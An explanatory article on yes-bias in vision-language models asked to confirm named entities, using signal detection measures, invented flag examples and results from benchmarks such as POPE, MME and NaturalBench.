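# Yes-bias in vision-language models asked whether an image shows a named entity

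## Yes/no identity questions and how a leaning towards "yes" is measured

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People ask VLMs to name what a picture shows and also to confirm a name, such as whether a building is Mukden Palace, whether a bird is a song sparrow, or whether a flag is the flag of Chad. A question that proposes an identity and asks for "yes" or "no" is a verification question. Yes-bias means that a model answers "yes" to such questions more often than the true answers warrant, whatever the cause. Not every model has the bias, and a model that leans towards "yes" on one set of questions may lean towards "no" on another.

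Three kinds of question can test whether a model recognises a picture of the flag of Chad. A verification question proposes one name: "Is this the flag of Chad?" A forced-choice question offers several names, such as Chad, Mali, Belgium and Ireland, and makes the model pick one. Open naming offers no names: "Which country's flag is this?" Blind guessing succeeds half the time on verification questions if half of the proposed names are right, a quarter of the time on a four-way choice, and almost never in open naming. The typical mistakes also differ, because only verification gives the model a single candidate that it can accept with one word. A forced choice has no "yes" to lean towards, though a model may still favour, for instance, the first option.

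The question format alone can change a score greatly. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked 18 VLMs for the common names of animals and plants in the same photographs, using two formats. On average, the models were right 3.9% of the time when they had to supply the name themselves and 64.5% of the time when they chose from four names. The distractors (the wrong names) were picked at random from the same taxonomic class, so a frog's name appeared with those of other amphibians. Guessing explains only part of the gap, since a model that guessed blindly whenever it didn't know the answer would still need to know about 53% of the answers to score 64.5%. People show a similar but smaller gap. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll after the 2008 US presidential election that asked which one issue had mattered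 most. The economy was chosen by 58% of respondents when it was on a list of five options, and named by 35% when there was no list.

### From image and question to "yes" or "no"

Most VLMs begin with an image encoder, a neural network that cuts the picture into small patches and turns them into lists of numbers. The model places these lists in its input sequence beside the tokens (words or parts of words) of the question. From there it works much like any other language model, a process Laubrock (2026) describes in *Represented but misread*. The model has several dozen layers, each of which computes an internal state for every position in the sequence. A mechanism called attention lets the state at one position draw on the states at earlier positions, but not later ones. To answer, the model converts the final layer's state at the last position into a probability for every token that could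 come next.

If the image comes first in the prompt, the states at its positions do not depend on the name in the question. The model has to compare the blue, yellow and red bands with the word "Chad" later, at the positions of the question and at the last position of the prompt. There, the information the model has extracted about the flag has to raise the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". The final probability also depends on other influences, including the wording of the question and how common each word is as a reply.

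Researchers determine a model's answer in two ways. One is to let the model write a response and look for "yes" or "no" in it. This works well for yes/no questions. Rayeed and colleagues collected 270,000 answers to questions about whether two photographs show the same animal, and all but 97 were just "Yes" or "No". The other 97 had the word inside a sentence. The second way is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to "Yes" and "No". Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, worked with text-only models. They added up the probability of "Yes" with and without a leading space, did the same for "No", and took the larger total as the model's answer.

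The log-odds measures how strongly the model leans towards "yes". It is the natural logarithm of the "yes" probability minus that of the "no" probability. At zero the two words are equally likely, and at +3 "yes" is about 20 times as likely as "no". Two flags with log-odds of +0.1 and +6 both produce the answer "yes", so recording only the word hides how much stronger the leaning is for the second.

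If a model is about to begin its reply with "This" or "The", it puts little probability on either "Yes" or "No", and comparing two tiny numbers may mean nothing. Laubrock, whose models judged texts, therefore left a condition out of the main comparisons if the two possible answers together received under 30% of the model's probability. Changing the order of the options in the prompt often flipped the answer, so Laubrock asked every question in both orders and averaged the results. When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the probability of "yes" also depends on that reasoning. Laubrock prevented this by closing the reasoning block while it was still empty, but the result gives little evidence of what such a model would answer after reasoning.

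### Acquiescence in people

Survey researchers encountered this problem decades before VLMs existed. They call it acquiescence, the tendency to answer "yes" or "agree" regardless of a question's content. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) gives the example of "Is the weather good?" and "Is the weather good or bad?", which ask for the same information but can get different answers. According to Pew Research Center, less educated and less informed respondents are more likely to agree with statements, and the tendency is stronger when an interviewer is present. Pew recommends replacing agree/disagree items with a choice between two opposed statements.

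The bias matters most when "yes" endorses something false. *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* draws on 60 published articles about what predicts false beliefs. Of the 28 that fielded a survey question about a false or conspiratorial claim, 27 used an agree/disagree, yes/no or true/false format. The paper argues that such surveys count respondents who agree out of habit as believers, and so overestimate how many people hold the belief. Flag questions have the same weakness. A habitual "yes" looks like a failure to recognise the flag if the test proposes only wrong countries, and like knowledge if it proposes only right ones.

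Bhatt and Ivanova give two explanations for why people lean towards "yes". The more common one is that people say "yes" for social reasons, such as wanting to appear agreeable, deferring to authority or avoiding an argument. Pew's observation about interviewers fits this explanation well. The other is that children, and possibly adults, may hear "yes" more often than "no", so that it becomes their default reply even when they have no wish to please anybody. Studies have found the tendency in children of several ages and cultures, but this does not by itself show which explanation is right, since children everywhere both defer to adults and imitate them.

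Bhatt and Ivanova used language models to distinguish between the explanations. A model trained on text learns how often words occur but has no standing with the questioner to protect, so it should lean towards "yes" if word frequency were enough to cause the bias. They tested 16 open-weight text models (anyone can download the weights) from four families on two sets of questions in which exactly half of the correct answers were "yes". All four families leaned towards "yes" on standalone questions about the properties of things, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun. Three of the four leaned towards "no" on questions about a short described situation. Bhatt and Ivanova conclude that the human bias is mainly social, since learning from text did not reproduce it.

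That conclusion seems a bit hasty, because the text in a training corpus is a poor stand-in for the speech that a three-year-old hears, and half of the 16 models had been further trained to follow instructions. The reversal between the two question sets is the stronger finding, and it matters for VLMs because a leaning measured on one set of questions may not hold on another. Braun also found, in English, German and Polish, that turning questions into a yes/no format significantly changed language models' answers. Someone who asks "Is this the flag of Chad?" has expressed no view, so the social explanation, though it sounds similar, differs from sycophancy, in which a model shifts its answer towards a view that the user has expressed.

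### Hits, false alarms, sensitivity and criterion

Measuring a model's leaning towards "yes" requires both questions that propose the right name and questions that propose a wrong one. The simplest measure is the yes-rate, the share of all answers that are "yes". It is informative only when compared with the share of questions whose true answer is "yes". If a model answers "yes" 78% of the time and the proposed name is right 50% of the time, its yes-rate is 28 points too high. Bhatt and Ivanova use a related measure, the number of "yes" answers minus the number of "no" answers, divided by the number of questions. On a balanced test, it ranges from −1 for a model that always answers "no" to +1 for a model that always answers "yes".

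Measuring "yes" answers separately for right and wrong names is more informative. The hit rate, H, is the share of questions proposing the right name that the model answers "yes". The false-alarm rate, F, is the same share for questions proposing a wrong name. A model that tells flags apart perfectly has an H of 1 and an F of 0, while a model that always answers "yes" has an H and an F of 1.

Signal detection theory turns H and F into one number for recognition and another for leaning. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) write in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that the theory applies to any area of psychology where someone has to discriminate between two types of stimuli. Right and wrong names for a flag are two such types. The theory assumes that each question produces some amount of evidence that the name fits the image. This amount varies from question to question, forming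 one bell curve for right names and another for wrong names, which is centred on a lower value and usually overlaps the first. The model answers "yes" whenever the evidence passes a threshold.

The distance between the centres of the two curves, in units of their spread, is the sensitivity, d' (read "d-prime"). The position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves is the criterion, c. Both follow from the two rates:

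d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It takes a proportion and returns the point on a standard bell curve with that proportion of the area below it, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. A d' of 0 means that right and wrong names produce the same evidence. A c of 0 means that the threshold is halfway between the two curves. A negative c means that the model says "yes" on less evidence than that, so it leans towards "yes", and a positive c means that it leans towards "no".

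It helps to see where the formulas come from. Put the midpoint at zero, so that the curve for right names has its centre at d'/2 and the curve for wrong names at −d'/2, both with a spread of 1. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses this form for an experiment on human memory, in which people judged whether an item was old or new. With Φ for the normal distribution function, the chance of a "yes" is

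H = Φ(d'/2 − c) for right names

F = Φ(−d'/2 − c) for wrong names.

Applying z to both lines removes Φ. Subtracting the second line from the first then gives d', and adding them gives −2c. The derivation assumes that both curves are normal and equally wide. The measures can be used even if this is not literally true of a VLM, but if the curve for wrong names is much wider than the other, say because the distractors range from absurd to nearly right, d' and c can no longer be cleanly separated.

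When a rate is exactly 0 or 1, z is infinite, and a model with a strong yes-bias will often have a hit rate of 1. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which replaces x/n, the rate for x "yes" answers out of n questions, with (x + 0.5)/(n + 1). Rayeed and colleagues apply it to every rate, not only to rates of 0 or 1. A model that answers "yes" to all of 100 right names and all of 100 wrong ones then has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 0.995, which gives a d' of 0 and a c of about −2.58.

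The correction makes d' depend on the number of questions. A model that makes no mistakes has a corrected d' of about 5.2 with 100 questions of each sort, but only about 3.4 with 10 of each. Chen, Daly and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the distortions introduced when calculating d'*, ran simulations of this kind of problem and found that the number of trials, the difficulty of the task and other features of a design can also distort d'. So values of d' near the ceiling, or from small tests, are not worth comparing to the second decimal.

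A researcher who has the log-odds can avoid the threshold. Laubrock computed d' from how the log-odds rank the items. For flags, this means measuring how often a randomly chosen question with a right name has higher log-odds than a randomly chosen question with a wrong name. A d' of 1.39 corresponds to 84% of the time. By this measure, even a model that answers "yes" to every question can have decent sensitivity, because its log-odds may still be higher for right names than for wrong ones.

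### An invented example with 200 flags

The numbers in this example are invented. Three models each answer 200 questions of the form "Is this the flag of …?", of which 100 name the right country and 100 name a wrong one.

| Invented model | "Yes" to 100 right names | "Yes" to 100 wrong names | Yes-rate | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 60 | 77.5% | 67.5% | 1.39 | −0.95 |
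| B | 76 | 25 | 50.5% | 75.5% | 1.38 | −0.02 |
| C | 40 | 5 | 22.5% | 67.5% | 1.39 | +0.95 |

For Model A, z(0.95) is 1.64 and z(0.60) is 0.25. Their difference, d', is 1.39, and c, the negative of half their sum, is −0.95. The log-linear correction is unnecessary for these rates and would lower Model A's d' to 1.35. For Model B, z(0.76) is 0.71 and z(0.25) is −0.67, so d' is 1.38 and c is about 0.

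Models A and B recognise flags equally well and differ only in how much evidence it takes to get a "yes". If Model A kept its d' but had a criterion of 0, it would answer "yes" to about 76 right names and 24 wrong ones, which matches Model B's counts to within about one flag.

The accuracy column is misleading on its own. Model B scores eight points higher than Model A but is no better at recognition. Models A and C tie at 67.5%, although Model A accepts most wrong names and Model C rejects most right ones. This is possible because accuracy on a balanced test is 0.5 + (H − F)/2, a formula given in notes from the University of Birmingham. Accuracy therefore depends only on the difference between the two rates, so adding ten points to both H and F makes the model answer "yes" more often without changing its accuracy. A model that answers "yes" to everything scores 50%, the same as one that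 flips a coin.

Such pairs also occur among real models. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied text models that had to decide whether a request called for a software tool. Two of them, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had nearly the same balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on requests that needed the tool and the accuracy on requests that didn't), at 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini used it on most requests, including many where it should not have. Balanced accuracy alone would not show whether a model needs to use the tool more often or less often.

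The yes-rate shows the direction of the leaning, but its distance from 50% also depends on how well the model recognises entities. A fourth model with the same criterion as Model A, −0.95, but a much higher sensitivity, a d' of 4, would accept nearly all right names and about 15% of wrong ones, for a yes-rate of 57%. Its overshoot would be 7 points, compared with 27.5 for Model A, although the threshold is equally far below the midpoint in both. So a newer VLM with a yes-rate closer to 50% than an older one's may simply be better at recognising things, and both H and F are needed to tell whether its leaning has changed.

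### Look-alike flags and awkward wrong names

The flags of Chad and Romania have the same three vertical bands in the same order, except that Chad's blue is slightly darker. If a model is shown Chad's flag and asked whether it is Romania's, almost everything in the image supports a "yes". The evidence for the wrong name is then nearly as strong as the evidence for the right one, so the two bell curves overlap almost completely and d' falls towards zero. Moving the threshold does not help, because any threshold that accepts "Chad" also accepts "Romania".

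The criterion c also depends on how hard the wrong names are to reject. Suppose that the invented Model B's 100 wrong names are replaced with look-alikes, and that it still accepts 76 of the right names but now accepts 69 of the wrong ones. Sensitivity drops from 1.38 to 0.21 and c drops from about 0 to −0.60, although the model needs exactly as much evidence for a "yes" as before. c changes because it is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, which moves up when the curve for wrong names does. A test designer can therefore produce a "yes-bias" in a neutral model by choosing harder distractors, or make one disappear by choosing easier ones. Dong and colleagues make the general point that a criterion computed from right-or-wrong labels depends on the benchmark's mix of examples, so values from different benchmarks are not comparable. Overlooking this is probably the most common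 mistake in reading claims about how biased a VLM is.

Rayeed and colleagues tested how hard distractors affect 18 VLMs. They showed the models two photographs side by side and asked whether both were of the same individual animal, using 500 matching and 500 non-matching pairs for each of five wildlife catalogues at each level of difficulty. In the easy version, the matching pairs looked alike and the non-matching pairs did not. On the zebra photographs, the models' average d' was 1.35 in this version and 0.39 when pairs were chosen without regard to appearance. In the hard version, the non-matching pairs looked as similar as possible and the matching pairs looked as different as possible. In this version, 17 of the 18 models had a negative d', down to −0.93, which means they answered "yes" more often to different animals than to the same one.

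A leaning, however strong, cannot by itself produce a negative d', or below-chance sensitivity. Laubrock explains that a bias shifts the threshold for all items equally and cannot make the evidence stronger for the wrong items than for the right ones. A negative d' means that the model relies on a cue that favours the wrong items, in this case general resemblance. MegaDescriptor, a system built to re-identify animals, did just as badly on the zebras in the same test, with a d' of −0.97.

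The criterion was negative for 17 of the 18 VLMs and became more negative as the pairs got harder. This resembles the arithmetic of the look-alike flags, except that Rayeed and colleagues changed the matching pairs as well as the non-matching ones. Evidence of a match should have fallen for the matching pairs and risen for the others, so the midpoint could have moved in either direction. The extra "yes" answers may therefore reflect a real change in how the models respond to hard comparisons, or they may result from the particular pairs used. The rates alone are not enough to tell which.

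A model that leans towards "yes" might accept names on weak evidence, or it might just favour the word "yes", and c does not distinguish the two. Dong and colleagues separated them by reversing the wording. Besides asking whether using a tool was a wise choice, they asked whether it was a mistake, so that "no" meant going ahead. Most of their models had leaned towards "no" in the original wording. In four of the 16 that they tested with reversed questions, this was largely a preference for the word "No". The other twelve leaned against using the tool under both wordings. The equivalent for flags would be to ask "Is this the flag of a country other than Chad?" A model that accepts Chad too easily should then answer "no" too often, while one that just favours the word "yes" should still lean towards "yes".

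### When it makes sense to lean towards "yes"

Tests of yes-bias usually propose the right name in half of their questions, but people outside a laboratory may propose it more often. Someone who asks whether a flag is Chad's has often seen a caption or already has a fair idea of the answer. If most of the names people propose are right, "yes" is likely to be correct even without the image.

Suppose that four out of five proposed names are right. The invented Model A, which leans strongly towards "yes", is then correct 84% of the time. Model B, which has no leaning, is correct 76% of the time, which is worse than the 80% a model would get by always answering "yes". The ranking from the balanced test is reversed, even though the two models still recognise flags equally well.

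Signal detection theory gives the best threshold exactly. An ideal observer adds the log-odds that the name is right before seeing the image to the log-odds that come from the image itself, and answers "yes" if the total is above zero. When a share p of the proposed names is right, the criterion that yields the highest accuracy is

c = −ln(p / (1 − p)) / d'

With p at 0.5 the best criterion is 0. With p at 0.8 and a d' of 1.39 it is about −1.00, so Model A's criterion of −0.95 is close to ideal when four names in five are right. Because d' is in the denominator, a model that is worse at telling flags apart should rely more on what is usually true. With p still at 0.8 and a d' of 0.5, the best criterion would be −2.77, which means answering "yes" practically every time. This may be another reason why the VLMs in Rayeed and colleagues' study answered "yes" more often when the pairs were harder,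 although that policy would be reasonable only if matching pairs were common, and half the pairs in the test don't match.

These measures treat a wrong "yes" and a wrong "no" as equally bad. That is reasonable for flags, but not for asking whether a mushroom is the edible kind, where a leaning towards "no" would be sensible even if most of the proposed names were right.

Laubrock tested whether text models adjust to being told how often each answer is right in the way an ideal observer would. The models judged whether a person or an AI had written a passage, and the prompt stated that either 20% or 80% of the texts in the study were by an AI. Between those two statements, an ideal observer would shift its log-odds by ln 16, or about 2.77, for every text. Models that had only been through pretraining, the initial stage of learning from large amounts of text, shifted by less. Most of the models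 trained further as assistants shifted by more, giving the stated share too much weight relative to the passage.

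## Benchmarks of paired yes/no questions

On a balanced test, a model that always answers "yes" still scores 50%. A paired test is stricter because it matches each question whose correct answer is "yes" with a close counterpart whose correct answer is "no". Paired accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model answers both questions correctly. Always answering "yes" scores 0% on this measure, and random guessing scores 25% on average.

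Paired accuracy also shows how often a model repeats itself. When it gives the same answer to both questions of a pair, exactly one of the two answers is right. It follows that

share of pairs with the same answer twice = 2 × (accuracy − paired accuracy)

A model with 55% accuracy and 10% paired accuracy therefore gives the same answer to both questions in 90% of pairs. The formula does not show whether the repeated answer is "yes" or "no", so a researcher still needs the yes-rate.

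Early datasets often had an unbalanced mix of "yes" and "no" answers. *NaturalBench* (2024) reports that "yes" was the right answer to 87% of the questions beginning "Do you see a…" in VQAv1, a collection of questions about images. A model could do well on those questions by always answering "yes", without using the image.

### POPE

Li, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced POPE in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* to measure how often VLMs report objects that are not there. They took 500 photographs from COCO, a collection in which annotators marked every object in 80 everyday categories, and wrote six questions for each photograph, such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Three of the six are about objects that are present and three are about objects that are absent.

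POPE has three versions, which share the same 1,500 questions whose correct answer is "yes" and differ only in the absent objects they ask about. The random version uses randomly drawn objects, and the popular version uses the objects most common in the whole collection. The adversarial version uses the objects that most often appear alongside what is in the photograph, so a photograph of a desk with a keyboard on it might come with a question about a mouse.

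Three of the five models that Li and colleagues tested answered "yes" to at least 95% of the questions in every version. InstructBLIP, the best of the five, answered "yes" for 93% to 94% of the present objects in every version, but its false-alarm rate rose from 16% with random absent objects to 31% with popular ones and 45% with adversarial ones. As with the look-alike flags, the extra false alarms raised its yes-rate, in this case from 55% to 69%.

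POPE's main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with the hit rate. F1 penalizes a bias towards "yes" less than a bias towards "no". A model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 50% and a hit rate of 100%, for an F1 of 66.7%, while a model that always answers "no" gets zero.

That leniency undermines one argument for POPE. Li and colleagues asked an early version of the model LLaVA the questions in four wordings, including "Can you see a chair in the image?" Its F1 stayed between 66.7% and 68.7%, and they concluded that POPE is stable under changes of wording. But the model answered "yes" to at least 95% of the questions in the standard wording, so its F1 was already close to that of a constant "yes". The result is therefore weak evidence that POPE is stable for models that answer "no" more often.

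They also checked the answers against the models' own captions. InstructBLIP answered "yes" about all 664 objects that it had mentioned in its captions, and MiniGPT-4 did so for 961 of 1,034. The answers and captions therefore largely agreed on the objects the models mentioned. But a yes-bias would appear among objects that a model accepts when asked and would never mention unprompted, which these figures don't cover.

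### MME's questions about actors, landmarks, posters and artworks

*MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is a broader benchmark with 14 subtasks, from counting objects to translating text. Every image has two questions, one whose correct answer is "yes" and one whose correct answer is "no", and both questions end with "Please answer yes or no."

Four of the subtasks concern particular people, places or works. The celebrity subtask has 170 images with a red box around one person, and the question is "Is the actor inside the red box named …?" The landmark subtask has 200 images. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a pair in which the same photograph appears with the correct name, "De Bataaf, Winterswijk", and a wrong one, "Porte Guillaume-Lion". These are verification questions, like the one about Chad's flag.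 The subtasks on film posters (147 images) and artworks (200 images) can be less direct. In the paper's examples, the film question is whether a film comes from the USA or the UK, and the artwork question is whether a work is a painting or a sculpture, which a model can answer without identifying the work.

The celebrity scores show what pairing adds. VisualGLM-6B had an accuracy of 50.9% and a paired accuracy of 2.4%, whereas random guessing would give about 50% and 25%. By the formula above, and provided that it always answered "yes" or "no", it gave the same answer to both questions for 165 of the 170 actors. WeMM, one of the best models at the time, reached 92.7% and 86.5%. OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 0% on both measures. Any constant answer would have given an accuracy of 50%, so GPT-4V almost certainly declined to identify the actors. Counting such refusals as "no" would make a model look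 biased toward "no".

Each image in MME has a question answered "yes" and one answered "no", but the same question may not have both answers across images. *NaturalBench* reports that "yes" is the right answer to MME's painting question 97.5% of the time, while a similar question about furniture always has the answer "no". A model can learn such patterns and ignore the images. To demonstrate this, the paper describes training GPT-3.5, without images, on half of the questions and answers from each of several benchmarks, including MME, and testing it on the other half. GPT-3.5 did much better than chance, and sometimes as well as a version of LLaVA trained with the images.

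### HallusionBench and NaturalBench

HallusionBench (2024) has questions about charts, optical illusions, text in images and reasoning. Chan and colleagues reproduce one example that uses two versions of a population chart. India ranks second in the original chart, while the altered one ranks the UK first, followed by China and the USA. The altered chart is a counterfactual image, which shows something familiar with a defining detail changed.

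Such images help to separate a default "yes" from an answer based on general knowledge. If a model answers "yes" when asked whether India comes second in the altered chart, either could be the cause. If it also answers "yes" when asked whether the UK comes first in the original chart, general knowledge can't explain that answer, and a default "yes" becomes more likely.

*NaturalBench* closes the gap in MME by pairing both images and questions. Each test item has two images and two questions, and the correct answers include one "yes" and one "no" for each image and for each question. For flags, an item could consist of pictures of Chad's and Mali's flags, each with the questions "Is this the flag of Chad?" and "Is this the flag of Mali?" Knowing which questions usually have the answer "yes" therefore doesn't help. The strictest score, group accuracy, is the share of items with all four answers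 correct. Random guessing gets all four right about 6% of the time, and always answering "yes" never does.

The images in an item are also similar by design. The researchers searched photo collections for pairs whose captions CLIP and BLIP-2, two older vision-language systems, had mixed up. ChatGPT then used the two captions to write questions that should have opposite answers for the two images, and the researchers kept a question only if two human annotators agreed on the right answer. This produced 5,800 yes/no and 1,800 multiple-choice questions. People scored above 90%, and GPT-4o scored more than 50 points lower.

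### The same model across benchmarks

Chan and colleagues ran LLaVA-1.5 7B, an open-weight VLM from 2023, on all four of these benchmarks in a study of how altering the model's attention affects it. The table shows the figures for the unaltered model and includes two more benchmarks. Winoground has pairs of captions that use the same words in a different order, and only one caption in each pair fits the image. SugarCrepe pairs true captions with versions that have one false detail, such as zebras that are spotted as well as striped.

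| Benchmark | True share of "yes" | Yes-rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 50.0% | 95.4% | 98.8% | 92.0% |
| SugarCrepe | 50.0% | 92.0% | 99.6% | 84.5% |
| HallusionBench | 42.2% | 89.8% | 92.0% | 88.2% |
| NaturalBench (yes/no) | 50.0% | 85.7% | 95.9% | 75.4% |
| POPE, adversarial | 50.0% | 57.9% | 90.1% | 25.7% |
| POPE, popular | 50.0% | 52.1% | 90.1% | 14.1% |
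| POPE, random | 50.0% | 49.7% | 90.1% | 9.3% |
| MME | 50.0% | 42.3% | 71.3% | 13.3% |

Chan and colleagues give only accuracy and yes-rates, but the last two columns follow from them. If A is the accuracy and Y is the yes-rate on a balanced test, then

H = Y + A − 0.5

F = Y − A + 0.5

This calculation is slightly longer for HallusionBench because its answers are unbalanced. The imbalance also makes accuracy easy to misread. LLaVA-1.5 7B scored 45.6%, while always answering "no" would have scored 57.8%.

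On Winoground, the model's accuracy was 53.4% and its paired accuracy 7.4%, so it gave the same answer to both questions in 92% of the pairs. That answer was nearly always "yes", since the model's yes-rate was 95%. Chan and colleagues also list an accuracy of 79% and a paired accuracy of 30.8% for MME, but these two figures cannot cover the same questions, because a model that gets 79% of paired questions right must get both questions right in at least 58% of the pairs.

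The bias is strongest where the wrong option resembles the right one. The model accepted 92% of wrong captions that contained exactly the same words as the right ones, but only 9% of randomly chosen absent objects. On MME the bias is reversed, and the yes-rate is about eight points below 50%. Easy wrong options partly explain the reversal. If a model rejects all of them, each right option it misses lowers its yes-rate further below 50%, and LLaVA-1.5 7B missed 29% of the right options on MME.

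POPE provides the clearest evidence for this pattern because the questions whose correct answer is "yes" are the same in all three of its versions. The hit rate on those questions is 90.1% in every version, so the whole increase in the yes-rate, from 49.7% to 57.9%, comes from more wrong "yes" answers as the questions about absent objects get harder. Winoground and MME are harder to compare because Winoground uses whole sentences, while MME mostly uses short questions about names and properties.

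Similarity alone can't explain the results at the top of the table either. If right and wrong captions gave the model nearly the same evidence, its hit rate and false-alarm rate would be close, but both could be around 50%. On Winoground both are above 90%, so the model must also have a low threshold for "yes". Chan and colleagues suggest that the model relies on a coarse overall impression of the image and the question, and answers "yes" when that impression isn't enough to decide. Such an impression is often enough to recognise a landmark, but not to notice that two words in a caption have been swapped.

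Other models from the same family lean differently on the same questions. LLaVA-NeXT 7B, a later model with better training and higher image resolution, had a yes-rate of 56.4% on MME, so it leaned towards "yes" where LLaVA-1.5 7B leaned towards "no". On NaturalBench, the larger LLaVA-1.5 13B had a yes-rate of 61.3%, compared with 85.7% for the 7B model, and its accuracy was nine points higher. The gain came from a weaker bias towards "yes", with a criterion of −0.33 for the larger model and −1.21 for the smaller one. The sensitivity d' works out at 1.07 and 1.05 respectively, so the larger model was no better on this test at distinguishing questions whose correct answer was "yes" from those whose correct answer was "no".

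### Two yes-rates for the same model and questions

Yin, Si and Wang (2025) also tested LLaVA-1.5 7B on POPE's COCO questions in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, as part of an argument about methods said to reduce hallucination. They report a yes-rate of 39.2% when the absent objects were chosen at random, compared with Chan and colleagues' 49.7%. When the absent objects were chosen adversarially, the two studies report biases in opposite directions.

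| POPE version | Study | Yes-rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Chan and colleagues | 49.7% | 90% | 9% | 2.61 | +0.02 |
| Random | Yin and colleagues | 39.2% | 76% | 2% | 2.75 | +0.66 |
| Adversarial | Chan and colleagues | 57.9% | 90% | 26% | 1.94 | −0.32 |
| Adversarial | Yin and colleagues | 42.6% | 76% | 9% | 2.05 | +0.31 |

The last four columns again follow from the studies' reported accuracies and yes-rates. Sensitivity is nearly the same in both studies, but the criterion differs by about 0.64 in the random version and 0.63 in the adversarial one. So the model recognised objects about equally well in both set-ups, but something made it require more evidence to answer "yes" in Yin and colleagues' tests.

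The method of choosing answers is probably not the reason. Yin and colleagues got the 39.2% yes-rate by always taking the model's more probable answer, and they got 39.8% when they drew answers at random according to their probabilities. The photographs and the choice of absent objects are nominally the same.

The most likely remaining explanation is the prompt. Chan and colleagues added "Answer only 'yes' or 'no'" to each question. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) gives the POPE prompt with "Please answer yes or no", and the original template has no such instruction. Yin and colleagues don't give their full standard prompt, but they found that adding "Answer Yes if possible" raised the 7B model's yes-rate by only one point in the random version, so it is unclear whether a milder instruction would raise it by ten. Software differences, such as how the images are prepared or what standard text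 comes before the question, could also contribute. The published details are not enough to determine the cause.

The yes-rate also depends on the source of the photographs. When Yin and colleagues used POPE questions about images from A-OKVQA and GQA, the same model's yes-rate with adversarial absent objects was 54.9% and 53.9%, compared with 42.6% on COCO. A reported POPE yes-rate for LLaVA-1.5 7B, such as 39% or 58%, is therefore incomplete without the source of the photographs, the version and the exact prompt. Comparisons between models are safer when one team has tested them all the same way.

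### Label errors in POPE

All of these figures depend on POPE's labels, many of which are wrong. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people recheck all 500 photographs. Of the questions labelled "yes", 9.3% should have been labelled "no" and another 13.8% were ambiguous. The original annotators had, for example, marked a scooter as a motorcycle, and a separate mouse and keyboard as a laptop. Ambiguous cases included whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. Errors were rarer among the "no" labels, of which 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous. In most of these errors, the annotators had overlooked something small or half hidden.

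POPE is not actually balanced, because its label errors are concentrated among the "yes" labels. After Neuhaus and Hein corrected the labels and dropped the ambiguous questions, 42% of the answers were "yes" in the random version and 44% in the other two.

This can change the apparent direction of a model's bias. InternVL2.5-26B had a yes-rate of 48.7% on the original random version, slightly below the supposed true share of 50%. On the corrected version its yes-rate was 45.5%, almost four points above the true share of 41.8%. Ovis2-4B seemed to lean towards "no" by six points on the original version, but its yes-rate on the corrected version was 41.9%, almost equal to the true share.

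The corrected labels also change the interpretation of the disagreement over LLaVA-1.5 7B. In the original random version, about 39% of the questions have a clear true "yes" and about 8% are ambiguous, so the true share of "yes" is between 39% and 46%, depending on how the ambiguous cases are decided. The 49.7% in Chan and colleagues' study, which looked neutral, is therefore too high, and the 39.2% in Yin and colleagues', which looked like a strong leaning towards "no", is just inside the range.

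As models improve, label errors account for a growing share of their apparent mistakes. *SpecLook* (2026) presents a faster way for a VLM to decide which parts of an image to inspect. Under the original POPE labels, 234 of the system's answers after a single look were wrong. Under the corrected labels, 137 of those answers were right, 41 were to ambiguous questions, and 56 were still wrong.

### Newer models

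POPE now barely distinguishes older models from newer ones. *VAPR* (Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2025) reports POPE scores of 85.9 for LLaVA-1.5 7B and 86.3 for the much stronger Qwen2.5-VL 7B. On NaturalBench, the same two models score 12.7 and 32.0. Given the error rates Neuhaus and Hein found, even a model with perfect vision would be only 85% to 95% accurate on the original POPE labels, leaving little room for improvement.

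These newer models still lean towards "yes". Wadhawan and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL favoured "yes" on NaturalBench, including when the right answer was "no", although they show this in a chart without percentages. The bias does seem less extreme than in older models. Chan and colleagues report that Qwen2-VL 7B was 75% accurate on Winoground. On a balanced test, a model with that accuracy can answer "yes" at most 75% of the time, compared with 95% for LLaVA-1.5 7B.

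Neuhaus and Hein tested 17 open-weight models on the original POPE questions. The models' yes-rates ranged from 39.0% to 51.5% with random absent objects and from 41.3% to 64.8% with adversarial ones. InternVL2.5-26B-MPO had the highest rate in both versions, and PaliGemma-3B had the lowest.

All of these are open-weight models released by early 2025. Few yes-rates have been published for proprietary models or for any model from 2026, so the 95% on Winoground can't be assumed to be typical of the VLMs people use now.

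### Chairs, captions and named entities

A POPE question is about whether any object of a given kind, such as a chair, appears in the image. The 80 kinds are so common that a VLM has certainly learned what they look like, so a false "yes" usually means that it misread the image or guessed from the surroundings. A question about Mukden Palace concerns one particular building. The photograph will normally show a large old building whether the name is right or wrong, so the model has to know what distinguishes Mukden Palace from similar buildings. If it says "yes" to a photograph of a different palace, it may have misread the image, or it may never have learned what Mukden Palace looks like. POPE provides no evidence about how models respond to names they barely know.

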